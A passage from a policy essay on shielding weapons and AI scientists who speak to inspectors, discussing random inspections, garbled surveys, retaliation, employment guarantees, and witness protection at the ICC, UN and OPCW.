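Whether 5 per cent is low enough depends on what the state does to people it suspects. In the earlier invented example, a scientist with a career to lose would speak if the chance of exposure was below 30 per cent, and one who feared for several lives would speak only if it was below 1.5 per cent. Suspicion of 5 per cent is not the same as a 5 per cent chance of exposure, but if the two are roughly equal, unprompted inspections would keep the risk well below the first scientist's limit. To get it below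 the second scientist's limit, inspectors would have to visit nearly every site every quarter.

The arithmetic also assumes that inspections look the same with or without a tip. Suppose the site has 20 rooms and inspectors without a tip open one at random, which gives them a 1 per cent chance of opening the right room in a given quarter. If inspectors with a tip go straight to that room, the chance that somebody talked rises from 21 to 84 per cent. Inspectors with a tip must therefore search all the other rooms too, and inspectors without one must also search every room.

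What inspectors find can also suggest that someone tipped them off. If they discover a hidden cluster 90 per cent of the time with a tip but only 30 per cent of the time without one, a discovery raises the chance that there was a tip to 44 per cent. Better search methods would therefore help to protect informants by making it more believable that inspectors had found the cluster on their own.

None of this works if inspections are rare. As Scher notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to make challenge inspections of any facility in any member state at short notice, and the state may not refuse. Because nobody has ever used this right, the first challenge inspection would practically reveal that somebody had talked. A cap on challenge inspections, such as the one proposed for AI, would also limit how many an inspectorate could use as cover for its sources.

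### Why threats need a clear signal

Economists have studied the same problem inside organisations. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a principal who wants to stop an agent from misbehaving and relies on reports from a monitor who can see what the agent does. The agent can credibly threaten to punish the monitor if the principal steps in. In weapons inspections, the principal is the inspectorate, the agent is the host state and the monitor is the scientist.

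They conclude that a principal who responds too readily to reports stops receiving them. If the principal intervenes only after a report, the agent learns from every intervention that the monitor talked, and can target its threats precisely. The principal therefore has to make its response less revealing, by sometimes intervening without a report or ignoring one.

A government could tell the four people who know about the hidden cluster that it will punish all of them if inspectors ever arrive. If inspectors come only after a tip and the threat works, the government never has to punish anybody. But if inspectors also have a 20 per cent chance of making an unprompted visit each quarter, the government has an 83 per cent chance of facing at least one within two years, even if all four keep quiet. After such a visit, it must either punish four loyal specialists whom it probably needs or show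 that it was bluffing.

Some governments would punish all four suspects without knowing whether any of them had talked. Saddam Hussein's government did not wait for proof, and a state with plenty of engineers might be willing to lose four to frighten the others. The unprompted inspection would then have harmed four people who said nothing. It would also make talking slightly less risky compared with staying silent, since silent scientists could be punished too, but this is an ugly way to encourage candour. An inspectorate should consider how a particular government treats suspects before it relies on unprompted inspections to protect them.

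### Random noise in a factory survey

Nobody has tried this on weapons scientists, but *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea on garment workers in Bangladesh. The researchers worked with a clothing manufacturer that employed more than 25,000 people. They surveyed 2,245 workers from two plants by telephone outside working hours, and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the previous year.

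The researchers questioned some workers directly and used what they call hard garbling with others. Under hard garbling, the system recorded every "yes" as a yes, but it also recorded one in five "no" answers as a yes. The interviewer explained this first and told the worker that at least one in every five responses would appear as a yes. If a supervisor saw the records, the worker could say that the computer had changed the answer.

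Under direct questioning in the basic version of the survey, 9.9 per cent of workers reported threats, 1.5 per cent physical harassment and 1.8 per cent sexual harassment. Garbling raised these rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points, after the researchers statistically removed the false yeses. The rates for physical and sexual harassment both almost quadrupled.

Removing the noise is simple because the researchers know how much they added. If π is the share of "no" answers that the system changes, then

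share who really answered yes = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

If 26 per cent of the recorded answers are yes and π is 20 per cent, about 7.5 per cent of workers really said yes. The researchers learn how common harassment is without knowing who reported it.

The worker's protection depends on how often a recorded yes is genuine. If s is the share of workers who really say yes, that chance is

1 / (1 + π × (1 − s) / s)

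If s is 5 per cent and π is 20 per cent, the result is 21 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the hidden cluster, except that a recorded yes takes the place of an inspection.

The researchers also tried two gentler methods. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some did not ask for the supervisor's name or the worker's team. Neither method clearly increased reporting by itself, but both showed signs of helping when combined with garbling. For inspectors, this suggests that a friendly manner is a poor substitute for giving scientists a way to deny having talked. The result calls for caution, because all the interviewers were women and the chatting may have put some men off.

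Confusion does not seem to explain all of the increases, although the workers had on average less than seven years of schooling. About 9 per cent of those in the garbled survey got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted every answer from these people as a no, the increases shrank but were still between 3.6 and 3.8 percentage points. The soothing tone of the explanation, which told workers that it was safe to report a problem, also seems an unlikely cause. All the workers had already received a strong promise of confidentiality, and those in the garbled survey did not report more on another sensitive question that everyone answered directly.

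The researchers could not check whether each report was true. They assumed that nobody would invent harassment, which is reasonable where complaining carries a stigma. That assumption is less safe for weapons scientists, who may want asylum or a reward, or hold a grudge.

An older method, randomised response, relies on respondents to add the noise themselves. They roll a die in private and say yes if it lands on certain numbers, whatever the truth. Many refuse to say yes when the die requires it, which makes the remaining yeses more incriminating. Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, concluded from theory and laboratory experiments that organisations cannot rely on randomised response over the long run, whereas noise added by the survey system keeps working. Inspectors should expect the same, so they cannot rely on innocent scientists to volunteer for long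 private meetings to give an informant cover, because few people would volunteer to look like informants.

If the inspectorate hides which inspections followed a tip by also making unprompted ones, scientists have to believe that it really makes them. An inspectorate that promised unprompted inspections and then cut them to save money would leave its informants exposed without their knowing. Publishing the number of inspections it makes each year would help, as long as it did not say which ones followed a tip.

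An inspectorate could also add noise to its files to limit the damage from a leak. Suppose all 200 employees of a laboratory are asked on a computer whether it has an undeclared cluster, and four say yes. Before the interviews, the system has chosen 40 people at random whose answers it will record as yes whatever they say. The file will show about 43 yeses, so a spy who stole it and picked one of those names would have about a 9 per cent chance of finding an informant. The inspectorate would not know who the four were either, but it would know that someone had really said yes, because the system chose only 40 people for automatic yeses.

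Fixing the number of false yeses at 40 is important for the inspectorate. If the system instead tossed a weighted coin for each employee, the number would typically vary by five or six either way, enough to hide four real yeses. Boudreau and colleagues used nearly fixed numbers for this reason, but warn that they protect people less if the data leak. A spy who knew that 40 yeses were false and saw more than 40 in the leaked data would know that somebody had talked.

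The answer to a yes/no question cannot tell the inspectors where the cluster is, but it gives them a reason to look harder. That may be about as much as they should expect from a noisy answer. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) says that a garbled report could justify sending a manager on a training course, but that firing one would need more investigation. Inspections suit this limit well, because a visit is a fairly mild response to a doubtful report, and what the inspectors find there can serve as evidence without anyone mentioning the report.

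A weapons scientist's situation is very different from a garment worker's. The researchers thought the danger of a leak in their survey existed only in workers' minds, whereas a scientist may face an intelligence service that is actively looking for informants. A worker wrongly marked as a complainer might feel awkward at work for a few days. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that garbling harmed workers' mental health or job satisfaction, but that is weak evidence about its effects on people whom a police state might interrogate. The experiment also did not compare different amounts of noise. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau 2026) describes a larger trial, with 5,377 workers, that aimed to do so.

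### Who should be in the room

A host state has good reasons for wanting someone present when a foreigner questions its scientists. An AI researcher could give away a valuable training method in a few sentences, and an interviewer could offer money or a visa. Faleh Hassan Hamza said that an inspector suggested he leave Iraq, and if his account is true, the concern has some basis. Scher suggests that "a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview" to guard against misconduct.

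An overseer who listens to the conversations is no different from an Iraqi minder, and would undo most of what the visiting scheme achieves. Scientists could not talk freely, even though the visits would still not reveal which of them wanted to.

The evidence from Iraq is mixed, so it is hard to say how much the minders suppressed. The IAEA was more relaxed than UNMOVIC about observers and still found most of its interviews helpful, and some scientists who stuck to the official story may have been telling the truth.

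Inspectors of AI research would find it harder to check a guarded answer than the IAEA's nuclear inspectors do. As Scher points out, data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. An inspector who wants to know whether six people have tried a forbidden algorithm has little evidence to check their answers against, and could not rely much on answers they give in front of an official.

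Which country does the overseeing also matters. A researcher born in one rival state may work in the other, so the "country of origin" may not be the host state. Such a researcher could be more afraid of an official from the country where their parents live than of one from the country where the laboratory is.

In the room that Baker and colleagues describe, the host state's representative can see that the interviewer hands over no money and make sure that nobody copies the laboratory's code, but cannot see what the employee reads or types. They also suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. That might ease a host state's fears of espionage, though a scientist would still have to trust whoever employed the interviewer.

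A host state might object that an observer who cannot follow the conversation cannot catch an interviewer who asks for trade secrets. One answer would be to record the interview and give the recording to a neutral judge, who would listen only if someone complained and would say only whether the interviewer had broken the rules. Scher proposes a similar role for an international judge, who could approve searches once the host state had consented to the judge's appointment.

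The scientist must not be able to get a copy of that recording, even though one who kept quiet might badly want it as proof. If he could prove his silence, he would soon have to, which was the problem with the tape recorders in Baghdad. Secret ballots prevent the same problem. If voters could take home proof of how they voted, a boss or a husband could demand to see it, and anyone who refused would look guilty.

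Agreed questions are a safer way to reassure the host state, and UNMOVIC's experience suggests that inspectors would not lose much by giving up vague ones, though they would lose the chance to follow up a surprising answer on the spot. The list of questions can also expose a source. If inspectors add a question about a particular warehouse to the spring interviews, the host state can guess that somebody mentioned it in the winter, and it will know how many people could have done so. To avoid this, inspectors would need to ask from the beginning about many places they have no reason to suspect, and keep asking about them in every round of interviews.

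## Career retaliation and guaranteed employment

An employer that suspects one of four people of talking to inspectors can let all four contracts run out at the end of the year and blame the budget, without finding out who talked. Nobody goes to prison, but all four, including the three who said nothing, may struggle to find similar work.

Career retaliation means harming a scientist's career because they spoke to inspectors. The most obvious form is dismissal. An employer can also demote the scientist, sometimes just by moving them off the project they know best, or blacklist them by warning other employers not to hire them. A government can withdraw a security clearance, the permission to handle secret material, and a weapons scientist without one can do little of the work they trained for. If a scientist from abroad holds a work visa that depends on the job, dismissal can force the whole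 family to leave the country.

### Why winning a case may not be enough

Employers often lay people off for lawful reasons, and a manager can always call a researcher unproductive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory dismisses 8 per cent of its staff in an ordinary year but 14 per cent of those who told inspectors something damaging. Retaliation then accounts for 6 of every 14 dismissals in the second group. A court that knew only these figures and asked whether retaliation was more likely than not would reject every claim, including the 43 per cent that were valid.

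A scientist who claims retaliation usually has some evidence, such as an angry email or a glowing appraisal from the month before the employer acted. But a careful employer sends no such email and waits a year before retaliating. Blacklisting is even harder to prove, because the harm is job offers the scientist never received. A security agency that withdraws a clearance may refuse to give its reasons on the grounds that they are secret.

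Scientists who win a retaliation case may get their old post and salary back, but a court cannot make colleagues trust them or share unpublished results. Their field will have advanced during the dispute, and a scientist whose visa lapsed may be living in another country.

If a scientist's evidence leads inspectors to find and close a banned laboratory, everyone who works there loses their job, including the scientist. A ban on retaliation would not help, because the closure is not retaliation. The lost job is part of L in the earlier inequality, the loss that a scientist suffers even without exposure. The former colleagues will also be looking for work, and some will end up making hiring decisions at other laboratories. An employment guarantee, a binding promise of paid work or equivalent income, covers this loss as well as a vindictive dismissal.

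### Thirty whistleblowers

Nobody has counted how many scientists lost their jobs for talking to weapons inspectors. The nearest figures are about whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports.

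Most results are given as ranges because the record was sometimes unclear. For example, retaliation was found in 17 cases and could not be ruled out in three more, so the rate lies between 57 and 67 per cent.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |
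| Career little affected | 23–40% |
| Career helped | 17–30% |

Four people, or 13 per cent, are known to have received death threats. Three of them worked for private companies, one of which was Nuclear Energy Services. Working for a private employer can therefore be more dangerous than a comparison with a police state suggests, though the threats may not have come from the employers.

Only four people are known to have sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but two later lost it. Whistleblowers who stay anonymous seldom become famous, so we can't infer from this that few want anonymity. Some may also have chosen publicity for safety, since an employer would have to punish a well-known whistleblower in public. That could work in a country with a free press, but an Iraqi scientist in 2002 could not have relied on it.

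Fame may distort the other figures too. Suppose that employers retaliate against only 20 per cent of whistleblowers, but that the victims are six times as likely to become famous, because a ruined career makes a better story. There would then be 120 famous victims for every 80 famous whistleblowers who suffered no retaliation. Victims would make up 60 per cent of the famous cases, which is about what Beri and Baker found. The bias could also run the other way, since an employer who retaliates harshly and early enough may prevent the story from getting out.

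The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it leaves out those who were ignored and those who were too frightened to speak, who may have had the most to fear. Nearly three-quarters of the cases happened in the United States, so they are weak evidence about employers in countries where the government controls the courts. With only 30 cases, even a random sample could easily miss the true rate by 18 percentage points in either direction. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common against well-known whistleblowers, but its percentages can't reliably predict how many of the people an inspectorate interviews would face it.

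A further reason for caution is that whistleblowers choose to come forward. At least 87 per cent of those in the sample had an apparent moral motive, and at least a third seem to have held a grudge. Inspectors who interview a whole department will mostly meet people with neither motive and nothing to report. Their employer also has less reason to punish them, since it sent them to be interviewed.

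Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their organisation, so their employers knew whom to watch. A scientist who answers an inspector's question may not have given anyone such a warning. But a whistleblower can choose when to speak, perhaps after finding another job, while a scientist whom inspectors summon has to decide by the day of the interview.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

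Governments have paid weapons scientists on a large scale, though not to get them to talk to inspectors. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay, and Western governments feared they would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre opened in Ukraine.

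By December 2017 more than 76,000 scientists had received ISTC grants totalling $569.4 million, according to the ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. That is about $7,500 per scientist over the life of the programme. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, put the usual payment for a senior scientist at $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average worker in Russia earned about $4 a day. The money was paid directly into the scientist's bank account, so the institute's director could not skim it.

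For most scientists, though, this was part-time work. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects at the two centres worked on them for 100 days or less, and only about 3 per cent worked 200 days or more. The agreements let them spend the rest of the year on other research for their institutes, which in Russia could include work on nuclear weapons. The centres' staff interviewed scientists confidentially about the projects but had no right to track what else the scientists did.

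The host government also had to approve every project before the donors saw it. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence never submitted one, so the Americans had no access to their senior scientists through the programme. An approval rule like this would be a serious flaw in a scheme to protect witnesses, because a government could withhold the money from the people inspectors most wanted to hear from.

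Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether such payments worked by surveying Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. In a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball said the survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. Of those with grants, 12 per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25 per cent of those without.

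The grants may not explain all of that gap, since a scientist good enough to win one probably had better prospects at home anyway. Ball partly answered this objection by pointing out that scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones, even though winning a Russian grant presumably takes talent too. But the survey recorded only what scientists said they would do, and those who lived partly on Western money had a reason to give the reassuring answer. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey. The Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample left out many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

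Even if the grants did halve the number of scientists willing to leave, that is only indirect evidence about candour. It suggests that a modest, regular income can change what weapons scientists are prepared to do. But the Russian government had approved the ISTC grants, and $22 a day is probably too little to persuade a scientist to defy the government by revealing a secret laboratory.

Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC). Its ambassador to Washington said the mission had been accomplished, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). The country had grown richer and found foreign aid embarrassing. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, thought Russia's security service also worried about scientists revealing secrets to Western partners. At that point 355 Russian projects worth about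 $155 million were still running, and the centre's director was negotiating for time to wind them down. The ISTC later moved to Kazakhstan.

### The Iraqi programme

In December 2003 the State Department announced a similar programme for former weapons researchers in Iraq. Its *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (2003) gave a figure only for the first stage, about $2 million. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the government had promised "up to $20 million" for later projects. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* described the programme as at least $22 million, much more than the government had committed. American forces had spent the previous months detaining Iraqi scientists, so officials had to explain their intentions. "It's not about catching people," one of them said in The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists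 in Iraq*.

Alexander Dehgan, a biologist, set up the programme's centre in Baghdad. In an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004), he recalled carrying large amounts of cash across the border because there was no way to transfer money into the country. He estimated that about 500 of the 40,000 people in Iraq's military industries were scientists worth recruiting, and he initially hired 50 as advisers to government ministries. They earned more than they had under Saddam Hussein, but they did not get the houses and cars his government used to hand out, and insurgents offered far more.

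David Kay, who had met many Iraqi scientists, complained in March 2004 that the American employment projects were moving much too slowly to stop weapons experts from leaving, according to the Arms Control Association's *Energy Department to Aid Iraqi Scientists* (2004). Fox News' *Squirrel Expert Woos Idle Brains* reported that twenty months after the invasion, the State Department was still seeking the $20 million. According to UPI's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005), a spokesman said in January 2005 that the programme had found civilian work for about 120 scientists. A leaked State Department telegram, *Cable 09STATE30442*, reported that the programme had just over 140 members in 2009, all on a monthly stipend.

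That is little more than a quarter of the 500 people Dehgan had in mind, and the cost is hard to establish. Hunter and Salama, in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*, found it difficult to trace how much of the money pledged for such schemes had gone to keeping and employing scientists. Meanwhile, the occupation authorities had moved almost 50,000 conventional arms industry workers to the Finance Ministry's payroll, with drastically lower salaries and few prospects. Liimatainen (2014), in *Cooperative Threat Reduction for Conventional Weapons Expertise*, argues that some of them later made improvised weapons for violent groups.

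Dehgan said the programme's goal had nothing to do with getting people to talk about the past, but it offers a hint about what encourages candour. At first the Iraq Survey Group would not share what it knew, so Dehgan's team began with incomplete official lists and a survey of scientific publications. He drove around Baghdad without guards in a battered local car, to take the same risks as the scientists, and set clear rules that applied to everyone. People then began to come to the centre voluntarily, bringing their CVs and recommending colleagues.

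Recommending a friend for a job is much easier than revealing where the anthrax went, but these people had reason to avoid Americans. They still came, for modest pay, when most people connected with the weapons programmes were, as Charles Duelfer wrote, trying not to be found.

Coming forward was dangerous. Dehgan (2004) said in *Rebuilding Science in Iraq, One Scientist at a Time* that working with the centre "could be a death sentence". Kay told Hunter and Salama that kidnappers also chose scientists because they thought scientists had money. A salary from the wrong source can therefore put a scientist in danger.

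### Cash rewards

A simpler idea is to pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty that results from their tip. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage. Money was at least part of the motive in only 27 per cent of their cases. This does not show that rewards fail, because only four of the 30 people had used a procedure that could have paid them. Experiments suggest that rewards increase reporting, but the evidence conflicts on whether they also weaken people's moral motives.

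A reward can tempt people to make things up, as can a visa that depends on useful information. In its 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people. These figures show how much sifting a reward scheme can require, but not how many people lied, because most of the other tips were probably mistaken, vague or too minor to act on, and awards can take years. By one account the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to do the sifting, or 500 to 800 tips per person per year.

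Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to punishment. A company gains little by obeying the law if regulators punish companies because of false tips, but it still has a reason to obey if regulators catch nearly all of them. This is a good answer for a financial regulator, which can often dismiss a bad tip from the documents, but a weaker one for a weapons inspector, who may have to visit a site to check a tip.

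Lying for a reward pays when

f × R > c

where f is the chance that inspectors accept the false report, R is the reward and c is what the liar expects to lose by trying. With a reward of $1 million and a 2 per cent chance of success, a lie is worth $20,000, which would tempt many people if the only penalty were a wasted afternoon. An employment guarantee that pays the same whatever the scientist says adds nothing to R, so it gives no one a reason to invent a laboratory.

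Rewards have another weakness in an agreement between states. The SEC pays its whistleblowers a share of a penalty, but a state that breaks an arms agreement may never pay one, so the inspectorate would have to find the money elsewhere. Beri and Baker also warn that a reward should be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a whistleblower and a wrongdoer could agree to break the law, pay the penalty and split the rest of the reward. If there is no fine, any cash reward fails this test unless the culprits face some other serious punishment.

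### What a guarantee would have to promise

The money should come from a fund that the parties to the agreement fill before the first interview, because a scientist cannot live on money that a government is still seeking a year later. An employer or host state can stop paying, and a scientist paid by a rival state looks like its agent, as the Iraqis who worked with Dehgan did. Dehgan had wanted to make the Baghdad centre an international organisation, partly to make it less of a target. By his account, the State Department's lawyers rejected the idea and then recommended it six months later, when it was too late.

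No fund could match every salary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A guarantee would need a ceiling, and the best-paid witnesses would have to accept lower pay.

How long the payments should last depends on how long the damage lasts. The average whistleblower in the 30 cases was 45. A two-year guarantee would cover only a tenth of the 20 years between that age and 65, which would be little help to someone shut out of their whole profession. But open-ended support also has problems. In 2007 GAO criticised a similar American programme for former Soviet scientists because it had no criteria for deciding when a scientist no longer needed help. A sensible compromise would be to pay the difference between the old salary and the new one until the scientist has held a comparable job for a few years.

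Scientists should be able to choose which country they work in. A job in their home country spares the family a move, but it leaves the scientist within reach of the people they have angered. The former inspector David Albright argued that Washington should stop trying to keep scientists in Iraq and get them out instead. If a scientist takes a job abroad, the family's permission to live there should not end when the job does, because otherwise the new employer would have the same hold over the scientist that the old one had.

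Scientists need meaningful work as well as a salary. Dehgan found that he could not simply pay senior scientists to sit at home, because they were used to status and to making a contribution. The work must also be allowed under the agreement, and such work can be hard to find for someone whose main skill is in a banned field. Funding should be tied to the scientist rather than the institute. Critics of the ISTC complained that its grants had helped Russian weapons institutes keep their staff and recruit young scientists.

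Payment should not depend on what the scientist said, because that would reward fabrication, as a conditional visa does. The exception would be a deliberate lie. Someone other than the interviewer should decide whether the scientist lied, because otherwise scientists will be afraid to mention anything they are unsure of.

Scientists should not have to prove that they lost their jobs because they talked, since the proof would expose them. The fund could instead support anyone who loses a job within, say, three years of an interview, for any reason short of serious misconduct. Suppose inspectors interview all 200 employees of a laboratory. In an ordinary year 16 would lose their jobs anyway, and retaliation adds four. The fund would then support 20 people instead of four and cost five times as much, but a claim would no longer suggest that the claimant had told the inspectors anything.

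A laboratory could abuse such a generous rule by dismissing unwanted staff soon after an interview and leaving the fund to pay their salaries. Charging the employer part of the cost of every claim would discourage this and make retaliation more expensive, without anyone having to establish which of the 20 had talked.

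## Who can enforce a ban on retaliation

A court can order a company to compensate a scientist it fired for talking to inspectors. But when the government wants to retaliate, the courts, police and prosecutors may all answer to it. In that case, a ban on retaliation is only a promise from the government the scientist fears. Iraqi officials said in 2003 that they were encouraging scientists to attend private interviews, but no scientist could hold them to it.

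Scientists most need protection from retaliation when their government has a secret laboratory, but that government also has the most to gain by breaking a promise not to retaliate. Someone outside the country therefore has to detect retaliation and penalize the government for it. The International Criminal Court, the UN's human rights bodies and the chemical weapons inspectorate have all tried to protect people who talk to them. Only the inspectorate deals with weapons scientists, but the other two have long experience with frightened witnesses.

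### Witnesses at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Article 68 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires the Court to protect witnesses' safety, well-being, dignity and privacy. Article 70 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to bribe witnesses, obstruct them or retaliate against them for testifying.

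The Court also moves people out of danger. By September 2025 it had protected or relocated 137 witnesses and victims, up from 119 a year earlier, according to the ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025). The total is cumulative, so most of these people were not newly at risk. The report's figure of 616 dependants is an estimate, which staff made by multiplying the 137 by a historical average of 4.5. Only 13 witnesses testified during the year, so protection evidently continues long after a witness leaves the courtroom. An inspectorate that promised the same would have more families to look after every year.

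The Court has no territory of its own, so it has to ask governments to take these families in. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that relocation depends on states' political will. None of the Court's 125 member states signed a new relocation agreement with it in the year to September 2025. The Court's files are also a target. In June 2025 it reported that it had suffered its second sophisticated cyberattack in two years. It said it had contained the attack, but witnesses under its protection would still want to know what the attackers had seen.

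The Court's worst experience with witnesses came in Kenya, where the suspects were running the government. More than 1,000 people died in violence after the 2007 election. The prosecutor charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, among others, and in 2013 Kenyans elected Kenyatta president and Ruto deputy president. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in December 2014 for lack of evidence. In April 2016 the judges ended the trial of Ruto and a broadcaster, Joshua Sang. Fatou Bensouda, then the prosecutor, said that 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify against them had withdrawn. One of the two judges who voted to end the trial called it a mistrial because of witness interference and political meddling.

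Interference may not explain every withdrawal, because some witnesses may have been lying. Bensouda herself said that a key witness against Kenyatta had admitted giving false evidence. But the Court failed to punish the interference it alleged. It issued warrants for three Kenyans accused of bribing witnesses. One of them, the lawyer Paul Gicheru, surrendered but died in 2022 before the judgment. The ICC report of October 2025 listed the warrants for Walter Barasa and Philip Bett as still outstanding, 12 years after the Court issued Barasa's. The law was adequate, but the Court had no police to arrest them.

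An inspectorate would have one advantage over the Court, because inspectors can act on a tip without naming its source, while a criminal court generally has to tell defendants who is testifying against them.

### The UN's list of reprisals

The UN relies mainly on publicity. Every year the Secretary-General reports to the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, on reprisals against people who have cooperated with the UN on human rights. The legal basis is a series of Council resolutions, which do not bind states as a treaty would. One of them, *Cooperation with the United Nations, its representatives and mechanisms*, welcomes senior UN officials' efforts to address reprisals, "including in a public manner".

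The 2026 report names 32 states. Eight of them, including China, Egypt, France and India, sit on the Human Rights Council, according to *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026) by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which campaigns on the issue. At least 43 people and four organisations suffered reprisals outside their own countries, according to Global Issues' *UN report warns of reprisals against those who collaborate in defence* (2026). Some faced detention or physical attacks, some lost their passports, and governments or others intimidated their relatives.

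The true numbers are certainly higher. The report left out verified claims involving four more countries because publishing them could have endangered the victims. Many people never complain, for fear of further harm. MENA Rights Group's *Intimidation and reprisals for cooperation with the UN*, which reported cases from five countries to the UN, included individual cases only with the victims' consent. In 2022, people in a third of the countries named had either avoided the UN or spoken to it only anonymously, according to Global Issues' *Human rights* (2022). A country may be missing from the list because people there are safe or because they are too afraid to complain.

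After the report, governments can answer the accusations in a debate. China, Egypt, Iran and Vietnam all rejected them in 2019, according to Reuters' *Many states inflict 'serious cruelty' on rights activists* (2019). Later reports follow up on earlier cases (United Nations, 2025), but being named carries no automatic penalty. China, Egypt and Vietnam were on the list again in 2026, as was Burundi, which was then standing for re-election to the Council. CIVICUS complains in *UN Must Investigate and End Reprisals, Travel Restrictions and Transnational Repression* that reprisals often receive no prompt and adequate response.

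Fear of being named may still stop some governments from retaliating, and those cases would not appear on the list. But the threat is weak for a government hiding a weapon, which risks sanctions or war if a scientist talks and only brief diplomatic embarrassment in Geneva if it silences him. The report also covers only cooperation on human rights, so an engineer who lost her job for telling the IAEA about centrifuges would not clearly qualify.

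### Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention lets inspectors interview anyone who works at a facility, but only "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". It thus provides for the kind of government minder that UNMOVIC tried hard to keep out of interviews in Iraq. The Convention contains no duty to protect witnesses like the one the ICC has.

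The OPCW improvised protections for people who had seen or survived chemical attacks in Syria. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, it interviewed witnesses in a neighbouring country and kept their names out of its report. It also passes evidence to a UN body that prepares prosecutions over crimes in Syria. It must first protect details that would identify witnesses, in line with what each witness has agreed to, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2025).

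That could not help people in government-held areas. After the attack on Douma in April 2018, the head of a medical relief agency told the Guardian that Syrian officials had subjected medics there to "extreme intimidation". Officials had reportedly seized samples and warned the medics that their families would be at risk if they spoke publicly. These allegations concerned medical staff, not weapons scientists. The OPCW's progress reports from 2026 give no count of witnesses it has protected or of any who came to harm, so its record is harder to judge than the ICC's.

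The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 made it possible to learn what Syria's weapons experts would say under a different government. Inspectors had already interviewed three people involved or possibly involved in the weapons programme in May 2024 (OPCW, 2024). But after more than a decade of consultations, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had found in Syria's declaration were still unresolved.

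Syria's new authorities gave inspectors full access to sites and personnel, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In August 2025 the inspectors met experts from the old National Authority, which had dealt with them under Assad, and received new information. At least some of the experts had probably known more than they had been free to say. Interviews and other sources led the team to four sites that Syria had never declared.

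The experts also described 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors did not reach the site until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly scrapped. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors saw fragments at the scrapyard that might have come from gas cylinders. The army opened an investigation.

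Nothing suggests that the experts suffered for this disclosure. But the inspectors had been planning the visit with the authorities since August, so officials had months to work out what the experts had revealed. Under Assad, the experts could have been killed if officials had found out.

By May 2026 inspectors had held several rounds of interviews, and at least four of the places they had visited looked like sites Syria should have declared, up from two in February. They had also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at other sites, according to the OPCW's report of May 2026. These findings did not come from the interviews alone, because the new authorities also handed over 37 boxes of documents and opened the sites. Syria's experts do seem to be speaking more freely, but it is easier to be candid about a fallen government's weapons than about those of the government in power. Attack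 survivors took part openly in OPCW meetings in The Hague in November 2026, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ahmad, 2026, *Survivors of deposed regime's chemical attacks participate in OPCW meetings*), but the new authorities welcome their accusations.

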